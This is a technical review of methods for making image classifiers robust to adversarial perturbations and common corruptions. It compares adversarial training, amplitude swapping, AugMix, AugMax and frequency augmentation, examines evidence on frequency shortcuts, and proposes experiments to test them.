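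Training on random noise would do little to protect a classifier against an optimised attack. The noise would cause an error only if it were ten times its typical size, which almost never happens, so training on it would barely change the weights. Random waves are stronger and more regular than this noise, but each changes only a few frequencies, while an optimised attack can change all of them together.

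Amplitude exchange also leaves phases unchanged in training, although a test in the amplitude-swap paper found that most of a PGD attack's effect survives in them. The test combined the phases of PGD images with the amplitudes of the corresponding clean images, and vice versa. On a normally trained Wide ResNet, the complete adversarial images caused 99.8% error, compared with 76.5% for adversarial phases with clean amplitudes and 36.0% for adversarial amplitudes with clean phases.

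### Combining the two defences

Adversarial amplitude swap trains on clean images and on images with adversarial amplitudes and clean phases. It kept most of the robustness of ordinary adversarial training (42.6% against 46.2% under the per-pixel attack) and was more accurate on clean and corrupted images (see the table above). It is a compromise, since amplitude exchange alone was six points more accurate on clean images and four points more accurate on corrupted ones.

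The paper states that the method also improves on standard training under common corruptions, but in this experiment it does so only at the two highest severities. Its average accuracy is slightly lower, at 85.2% against 85.4%. When FGSM replaced PGD in training, the method improved the average by one point in the Wide ResNet and two in a ResNet-18. The paper's standard models score about ten points higher on CIFAR-10-C than those in other studies, so its corruption scores are comparable only with each other.

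The swap may also make single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute, more reliable. A ResNet-18 trained on clean and FGSM images was 87.4% accurate under the FGSM attack used in training, but only 3.4% accurate under PGD. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network withstands the attack it was trained on and little else. With adversarial amplitudes, accuracy under PGD was 30.6%. A better attack might lower all the figures for robust models, because the paper does not use AutoAttack and its stated PGD step size, 0.1, is larger than the per-pixel limit.

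Combining AugMix with ordinary adversarial training improves corruption accuracy only if the perturbations are small. When Kireev and colleagues added small adversarial perturbations to AugMix, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 88.6% to 89.0%. A variant that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels reached 89.6%, and on the 100-class ImageNet subset it raised AugMix's score from 59.3% to 61.1%. When Wang and colleagues combined AugMix with standard PGD training on CIFAR-100, corruption accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 62.7% for AugMix alone.

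Using separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images may reduce the harm that adversarial training does at low frequencies. AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues, does this, as AFA does for clean images and images with added waves. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp kept accuracy on fog at 88.2%, almost equal to standard training, but accuracy on contrast still fell by eight points.

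### Optimising the augmentation instead of the pixels

AugMax searches for harmful ways to combine ordinary image edits. It draws the edits at random, as AugMix does, but then chooses the blending proportion $m$ and the chain weights $w$ to raise the loss:

$$(m^*,w^*)=\arg\max_{m,w}\ L\big(f(g(x;m,w)),y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the mixed image, $m$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The search takes up to five gradient steps on ImageNet and ten on smaller datasets. It adjusts only a few numbers, so it can't construct a fine pattern aimed at particular pixels. Training uses the correct label for both the clean and the AugMax image, and a Jensen-Shannon loss compares the predictions for the clean, AugMix and AugMax versions.

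Wang and colleagues also tried optimising other parts of the process, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | What the search optimises | Clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| AugMix | Nothing | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| AugMax | Mixing weights | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| AdvMix | Settings of the edits, such as rotation angle | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| AdvMax | Settings and mixing weights | 56.6 | 38.7 |
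| PGD training | Pixels | 60.9 | 47.7 |

Only the most restricted search beats AugMix, and optimising everything is worse than standard training. For common corruptions, variety matters more than finding the hardest examples. AugMax's small advantage is also partly due to a special normalisation layer. When Wang and colleagues used that layer with both methods in a Wide ResNet, AugMax beat AugMix by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and 0.9 on CIFAR-10-C.

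Vaish and colleagues designed AFA partly as an alternative to AugMax that needs less computation. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and AugMix as the ordinary augmentation, AFA reached 41.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 68.1% on clean images, compared with 36.5% and 66.5% for AugMax. But AFA was trained with plain cross-entropy and AugMax with the Jensen-Shannon loss. When AFA was trained with the Jensen-Shannon loss, it scored 36.8% on ImageNet-C and 65.0% on clean images. The loss therefore accounts for nearly all of AFA's lead in corruption accuracy and all of its lead in clean accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested AugMax with plain cross-entropy.

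On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two methods are within half a percentage point of each other in corruption accuracy when they use the same loss. Random waves can therefore do about as well as an optimised mixture of edits while using less compute, but these results don't show that waves are better.

### Training cost

Vaish and colleagues count about twice as many arithmetic operations for AFA as for standard training, and eight times as many for AugMax. The difference in training time may be much smaller. Wang and colleagues found that AugMax took only about twice as long as standard training on ImageNet, perhaps because they use a faster search that can stop early.

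| Method | Cost relative to standard training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.2 to 1.4 | Time on ImageNet or its 100-class subset |
| PRIME | 1.3 | Time on the 100-class subset |
| Adversarial training, one step | 1.5 | Time on the 100-class subset |
| AFA | 2 | Operations |
| AugMax | 2.0, or 8 | Time on ImageNet, or operations |
| Adversarial training, several steps | 14 | Time on ImageNet |

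The times for PRIME and the lower figure for AugMix come from Modas and colleagues. A ResNet-18 would take just under three days to train for 90 epochs on ImageNet with standard training and 39 days with multi-step adversarial training, at the speeds Wang and colleagues measured on one GPU.

Lower compute is a strong reason to choose random augmentation only when the alternative is adversarial training with a multi-step search. For the small perturbations that work best on common corruptions, Kireev and colleagues needed only one step, which takes about as much compute as the random methods. The better reason to prefer augmentation in that case is its higher accuracy, particularly on larger images.

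### Snow and rain on traffic signs

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares adversarial training and AugMix with a third approach, model-based training. A generative network first learns to add realistic snow or rain to images. The classifier then trains on one random version of each image, the most harmful of ten random versions, or a version found by taking ten gradient steps on the generator's settings.

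The images were 32 by 32 pictures of traffic signs in 14 classes. In the heaviest rain, standard training gave 57.9% accuracy, adversarial training 54.0%, and AugMix only 29.7%. Random model-based versions gave 59.2% and optimised ones 62.8%. Training on milder generated rain gave higher accuracies of 66.1% and 70.2%. In the heaviest snow, AugMix was again the worst, at about 55%, and all three model-based methods reached about 76%.

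Here too, the kind of change made to the training images mattered more than whether it was optimised to be as harmful as possible. Once the images resembled the test damage, optimisation added little. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the best random and optimised versions on accuracy and calibration in heavy snow and rain. Of these four comparisons, only accuracy in rain showed a statistically significant difference.

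The experiment is a severe test for AugMix but not a completely fair one. The network had only two convolutional layers, AugMix ran without its consistency loss, and the generator had learned the same kinds of weather that appeared in the test. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues included neither frequency augmentation nor attacks optimised for each image, so their results cannot rank AFA or AugSVF against the model-based methods.

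### Which defence suits which threat

| Threat | Best-supported choice | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and other fine-grained damage | PRIME or AugMix, possibly with added waves | Much of the gain may come from resemblance to the test corruptions |
| Fog and contrast changes | A varied mixture of ordinary edits, such as AutoAugment | Gaussian noise and adversarial training can both make the network worse |
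| Weather damage of a known kind | Model-based training | Needs example images; the evidence here is one small study |
| A single Fourier wave | AugSVF | Tested on small images, with frequencies that were in its training |
| An attack optimised for each image | Multi-step adversarial training | High computing cost and lower clean accuracy |
| One optimised pattern for all images | Adversarial training with at least the same size limit | No direct comparison with frequency augmentation |
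| Optimised attacks and common corruptions together | Adversarial amplitude swap | Untested against AutoAttack; little or no gain on mild corruptions |

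## Tests of whether the frequency bias is removed

Heat maps and corruption benchmarks measure errors, which can fall without any change in how a network recognises objects. The claim that training has removed the frequency bias could mean three things. The network may be less sensitive, making fewer errors when waves are added to images. It may rely on many frequencies instead of a few to recognise objects. Or training may no longer tend to find solutions that use few frequencies when others fit the data equally well.

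Sensitivity to a frequency and reliance on it are the same in a linear model but can differ in a deep network. For example, a deep network can discount stripes that cross the whole picture while still identifying zebras by the stripes on their bodies.

Adding waves to test images measures only sensitivity. To measure reliance, researchers delete frequencies from clean images and check what the network still recognises. Training preference is the hardest to test, because the training data must allow several solutions and the experimenter must find out which one the network learned. Nearly all the evidence on AFA and AugSVF concerns sensitivity, and most reliance tests have examined other kinds of augmentation.

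### Recognising a class from a few frequencies

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a class in place of the object's meaningful features. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They deleted one frequency at a time from the test images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. The class's dominant frequencies are the 5% whose deletion raised the loss most. They then tested the network again with only these frequencies left in the images.

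If the network still recognises most images of the class, the dominant frequencies are enough for recognition. Those frequencies may carry real information about the object, so this is not necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues therefore also kept the same frequencies in images of the other nine classes. If the network gives many of these images the same label, it is responding to the frequencies regardless of the object.

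The table shows results for a ResNet-18. The first number in each cell is the true positive rate, the percentage of filtered images of the class that the network recognises. The second is the false positive rate, the percentage of other filtered images that it wrongly assigns to the class. Stylised training replaces the textures of objects to emphasise their shapes.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Average of ten classes |
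|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 | 28.6 / 4.1 |
| AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 | 7.2 / 1.1 |
| AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 | 24.2 / 4.6 |
| Stylised images | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 | 25.0 / 9.0 |

AugMix largely removes the zebra shortcut but strengthens the one for container ships. Stylised training removes both but creates a new one for Siamese cats. AutoAugment reduces the shortcuts in all three classes, but its accuracy on whole images is 86%, compared with 92% for standard training. Wang and colleagues conclude that suitable augmentation may partly reduce shortcuts, but that networks still learn new ones from the augmented data.

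A low true positive rate may mean that the network uses a wider range of frequencies, or only that the heavily filtered images confuse it. The samples are also small, with 50 test images per class, so one image changes a class's true positive rate by two percentage points.

Larger networks also have shortcuts. A ResNet-50 recognised 70% of container ships from their dominant frequencies and gave the same label to 23% of the other images. Wang and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on images filtered with the dominant frequencies of the stylised ResNet-18. The transformer recognised 92% of the ships and 82% of the cats, with false positive rates of 25% and 22%. Since these frequencies were selected without using the transformer, the shortcuts probably come largely from the data.

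Wang and colleagues then tested the networks on drawings, paintings, toys and other depictions of related classes, with horses in place of zebras. None of the four ResNet-18s labelled more than 3% of the horses as zebras, which they treat as a sign of a remaining texture shortcut. This evidence seems weak, because stripes do distinguish zebras from horses and the networks had not been trained on horses.

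The stylised network had the highest average accuracy on these unfamiliar images (49%, against 37% for standard training), although it also had the most false positives in the shortcut test. Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy on new images can be misleading when those images contain the same shortcut. But the result also shows that a network can generalise better without having fewer shortcuts by this measure.

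### Adversarial changes to the spectrum

He and colleagues state this work's findings more strongly than the original paper does. They write that earlier augmentation methods "learn more frequency shortcuts instead", and cite AugMix and style augmentation. Their figures for these two methods match the averages in the table above. They treat higher true and false positive rates as signs of more shortcuts, but AugMix lowered the true positive rate from 28.6% to 24.2% and raised the false positive rate only from 4.1% to 4.6%, or about 24 more errors in 4,500 classifications.

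The claim is better supported for style augmentation, where the false positive rate more than doubled, although Siamese cats account for about 60% of the false positives. He et al. leave out AutoAugment, which has the lowest averages in the original study.

Their own method has two modules. Both change amplitudes, keep phases and use the network's gradients to find harmful changes. The first, Adversarial Amplitude Uncertainty Augmentation, selects a square of low frequencies with a random width of up to half the spectrum. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the image's amplitudes there, and how much each varies between images in the batch ($\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$). The new amplitudes are

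$$|F'|=\frac{|F|-\mu}{\sigma}\,(\sigma+d_\sigma\Sigma_\sigma)+\mu+d_\mu\Sigma_\mu$$

Five gradient steps adjust $d_\mu$ and $d_\sigma$ to raise the loss. The module therefore changes the overall level and contrast of the low-frequency amplitudes by amounts that depend on how much real images differ.

The second module, Adversarial Amplitude Dropout, measures how strongly the loss depends on each amplitude and rescales these sensitivities to run from 0 to 1. It then deletes each frequency with a probability equal to its rescaled sensitivity, so a frequency at 0.8 disappears from 80% of the altered images. (The printed formula subtracts the largest sensitivity where it should presumably subtract the smallest. As printed, it would never delete anything.)

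| Training | True positive rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6 | 4.1 |
| Amplitude mixing (Xu and colleagues) | 27.4 | 4.8 |
| Low-frequency module alone | 26.5 | 6.8 |
| Dropout module alone | 28.0 | 8.3 |
| Both modules | 21.2 | 3.0 |

Only the two modules together clearly lower both rates. He and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency module alone still allows shortcuts at high frequencies. This would not explain why the dropout module, which can delete any frequency, has an even higher false positive rate when used alone.

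On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the full method raised accuracy on unfamiliar styles from 46.1% to 67.9%. Without the dropout module, it reached 66.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came with the remaining module, which by itself increased false positives on ImageNet-10. The datasets differ, but this makes it doubtful that fewer shortcuts explain the better generalisation. He et al. also acknowledge that the reliability of the shortcut measure is unexplored.

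He and colleagues accept that networks first learn the frequencies that dominate the data. Their method leaves this preference in place and keeps changing the data so that the same frequencies do not always dominate.

### Training on known shortcuts

In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) use one network's shortcuts to design training images for another. They first find each class's dominant frequencies in an ordinary ResNet-18 by removing frequencies one after another and restoring any whose removal harms classification too much. They then train the new network with some images reduced to the dominant frequencies of a different class, leaving the labels unchanged. For example, an image of a truck might keep only the frequencies that the first network used for frogs. Those frequencies then appear with both labels, so they no longer identify frogs reliably.

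With half of the training images filtered, a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 77.5% to 81.4%, and its accuracy on clean images stayed at 92.1%. AugMix alone reached 83.5% on corrupted images, and adding DFM-X raised this to 84.6%. DFM-X helped least with blur. Wang and colleagues aimed to change which frequencies the networks rely on, and they attribute the gains to the use of a wider range. This remains a conjecture, because they measured robustness but not the new networks' dominant frequencies.

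It also tested ResNet-18s with ten steps of PGD. At 4/255, accuracy was 38% with standard training, 43% with AugMix, 46% with DFM-X and 51% with both. At 8/255, the figures were 10%, 12%, 14% and 17%. PGD results are therefore available for AugMix without adversarial training, but apparently not for PRIME or AFA. The attack seems weak, because a normally trained Wide ResNet in the amplitude-swap experiments kept only 0.2% accuracy at 8/255. The ranking may be informative, but the absolute figures probably overstate robustness.

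### Shortcuts on the full ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow and can miss groups that matter only together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, used a search in stages instead. The search divides the spectrum into large patches, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures the loss for each class on images that contain only those frequencies. After many random draws, it repeats the process within the best sets, using smaller patches. Six stages leave about $0.6^6$, or 5%, of the spectrum. For a ResNet-18 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this took 220 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method.

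Wang and colleagues found frequency shortcuts, most of which corresponded to textures, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The shortcuts could help on unfamiliar test sets that preserved texture, but they impaired performance on renditions such as sketches and cartoons.

Repeating the search five times on CIFAR-10 produced sets of frequencies that had similar losses but were not always the same. For aeroplanes, the resulting stripes differed in direction. Augmentation that disrupts one set may therefore leave another that works equally well.

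The study's description of its experiments mentions neither PRIME nor AFA. AFA's developers have released trained models and the code for this search, so it should be possible to look for shortcuts in AFA models without training new ones.

### When reliance moves to other frequencies

A network that stops relying on one frequency band may start relying on another. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which fine patterns matter more than shapes, such as classifying tissue, fabric and ground surfaces. They removed one narrow frequency component at a time from the test images and measured the fall in accuracy. For ground surfaces, the lowest component accounted for 28% of the total fall.

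They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, although the networks now had less information. On tissue images, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. The low frequencies had evidently kept the network from using finer patterns that were better predictors. On CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.6%.

Removing low frequencies also raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. But Şirin and colleagues filtered the test images after adding the fog, so the filter removed much of the damage before the images reached the network. As the networks came to rely more on high frequencies, they became more sensitive to damage there. Under Gaussian blur, their accuracy rose in some tests and fell in others. The linear model behaves similarly, since it can avoid the penalty from added waves by relying on frequencies where training adds none.

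Şirin and colleagues measured reliance directly, by removing frequencies from test images. Shao and colleagues examined whether reliance explains robustness, but estimated reliance from the spectrum of successful adversarial perturbations, which is strictly a measure of sensitivity. They analysed networks trained both to classify images and to make their last internal layer match recordings from one of seven visual regions of the human brain. Networks matched to later regions withstood adversarial attacks better and were relatively more sensitive to frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Across these networks and the controls, relative sensitivity to the 28-to-56-cycle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

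Yet ordinary networks became less robust when steered towards that band. Robustness still fell when they were also steered towards the lowest frequencies, which made their sensitivity profile more like that of the brain-guided networks. Steering towards the lowest frequencies alone shifted the profile far more than brain guidance had, but improved robustness only modestly at best. The correlation therefore did not reflect a simple causal effect. Shao and colleagues suggest that frequency reliance changes as a by-product of learning more human-like features, and that how networks organise those features may matter more.

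In a separate test, they scrambled a single band in some of the training images to make that band less useful. Robustness fell when they scrambled the band from 28 to 56 cycles, and fell further when they scrambled everything below 3.5 cycles. Disrupting a band in training can therefore make a network less robust overall. But scrambling removes information from the image, while a moderate added wave leaves most of it intact.

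### Does training still have the same preference?

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, tried to make CIFAR-10 networks use fine detail. They replaced each training image's low frequencies with those of an image from another class but kept the original label, so the label matched only the high frequencies. They tested the networks on clean images with all waves of up to 12 cycles removed. Accuracy rose from 16% with ordinary training to 64%. On images that contained only those low frequencies, accuracy fell from 82% to 10%, the level of random guessing.

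Lin and colleagues tracked how sensitive the loss was to each frequency during training. The networks' reliance on different frequencies had changed almost completely, but they still learned low frequencies first, even though these no longer predicted the label. They then moved on to high frequencies sooner than usual. Lin and colleagues attribute the early preference to the greater energy of low frequencies in the images.

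In another test, they strengthened the images' high frequencies. Accuracy on images containing only frequencies above 12 cycles rose from 27% to 68% when each class had its own filter, but fell to 16% when all classes shared one. The order in which the network learned frequencies early in training was similar in both cases and followed the new spectrum. Energy therefore seems to influence which frequencies a network learns first, while the connection with the labels seems to influence which it ends up using.

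The synthetic images of Wang and colleagues show that a network need not learn low frequencies first. One of their four classes contained waves from a single frequency band, while the others had waves from several. The network learned the single-band class first whichever band it used, including the highest. Both studies varied the data and kept the training procedure fixed, so neither shows that an augmentation changed the procedure's frequency bias.

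Adding waves can change the frequency bias in a linear model with squared loss, but not in the classification setting, where the model's layers still determine the norm that training minimises. There is no comparable result here for deep networks trained with AFA or AugSVF. Such a network might rely on more frequencies only because the waves made the ones it would normally use unreliable. If training continued without the waves, it might go back to relying on fewer frequencies.

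### Fine-tuning on blur or noise

Fine-tuning on one kind of image corruption can improve accuracy on that kind without helping much with another. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned separate copies of a pretrained ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet images. (By "adversarial" they mean ordinary corruption, not optimised attacks.) Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to 75%. Training on blur made little or no difference to accuracy on noisy images, and vice versa.

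Gao and colleagues also examined the network's internal features with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They measured how similar these features were for an image and its corrupted version. Fine-tuning hardly changed the similarity, even though the network reached the correct answer in earlier layers than before. This suggests that the fine-tuned network made better use of features it already had.

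The evidence that the features are unchanged has limits. The comparison covers individual image patches near the end of the network, but the classifier uses a separate summary token, which may have changed more. The fine-tuning was also brief. Training on one type of blur or noise provides much less variety than AFA, which draws waves of every frequency and direction, so AFA could well transfer better. Its large gains on random noise, after training on regular stripes, suggest that it does.

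### The case for covering the frequencies

The strongest direct evidence that AFA changes more than the final prediction is a plot by Vaish and colleagues, in which the network's internal features kept copies of different photographs with added waves further apart. These waves came from the same distribution as the training waves, so the plot is evidence of lower sensitivity to familiar patterns. It does not test which frequencies the network needs to recognise a clean image.

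The smaller convolutional weights of the AFA network are weaker evidence. PRIME shrank the weights about as much, and adding AFA to PRIME shrank them no further. The reduction is also little evidence of lower sensitivity. Smaller weights usually suggest a smoother function, but these layers feed into batch normalisation, so halving every weight in a filter barely changes the normalised output. Nor does the reduction show which frequencies the filters respond to.

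A more practical defence of these methods is that, against single waves, it may not matter whether the network has spread its reliance across frequencies or learned to discount stripes. Training can cover every frequency, and if the network then resists every such wave, its users are protected either way. Reliance on a few frequencies may even be harmless if they remain informative wherever the network is used.

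This argument is sound for a known, limited attack. It is less convincing for combined waves, optimised patterns or unforeseen damage, because training cannot cover all of them. In the fog-noise experiment, for example, the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves but less robust to real fog.

### An experiment that would decide

The most informative test would leave a band of frequencies out of training and then test the network at those frequencies. None of the studies above did this with added waves. On CIFAR-10, an experimenter could train one network without waves, one with waves at every frequency, and one with waves at every frequency except those between 9 and 12 cycles. That band contains about a fifth of the available waves. All three networks should see the same number of copies of each image, so that extra training does not explain the result.

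To measure sensitivity, the experimenter would add each wave in the gap to the test images and record the average and worst error. To measure reliance, they would scramble the same band in clean test images and see how much accuracy falls, then do this for the other bands to find out whether reliance has moved. These are the main possible results for the network trained with the gap, compared with the network trained without waves:

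| Error from waves in the gap | Reliance on the gap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Training protected only the frequencies it included |
| Higher | Higher | The network shifted its reliance into the gap |
| Lower | Unchanged | The network learned to discount stripes in general |
| Lower | Lower | The network now relies less on this band, even without training waves there |

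The last result would support a real change in reliance, provided that the network had not become equally dependent on another band.

The training waves would have to contain little or no energy at frequencies inside the gap. AFA's waves often spread into neighbouring frequencies, so the training waves should complete a whole number of cycles and be weak enough to avoid much clipping. Rotating or shearing an image after adding a wave could also move the wave into the gap by changing its direction or frequency. A very narrow gap would show little, because a small filter responds almost identically to waves of 12 and 13 cycles. Varying the gap's width would show how far protection extends beyond the training frequencies. A second gap at low frequencies would also be useful, since networks seem less robust to coarse disturbances.

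A further test is needed to show whether the augmentation changes which signals a network tends to learn. An experimenter could add two artificial signals to every training image, one at a single frequency and one spread over twenty, each sufficient to identify the class. Removing each signal in turn at test time would show which one the network relied on. If networks trained with added waves relied on the spread-out signal more often than networks trained without them, the augmentation would have changed that tendency. The waves would have to avoid the frequencies of both signals, because otherwise they might only make the single-frequency signal less reliable.
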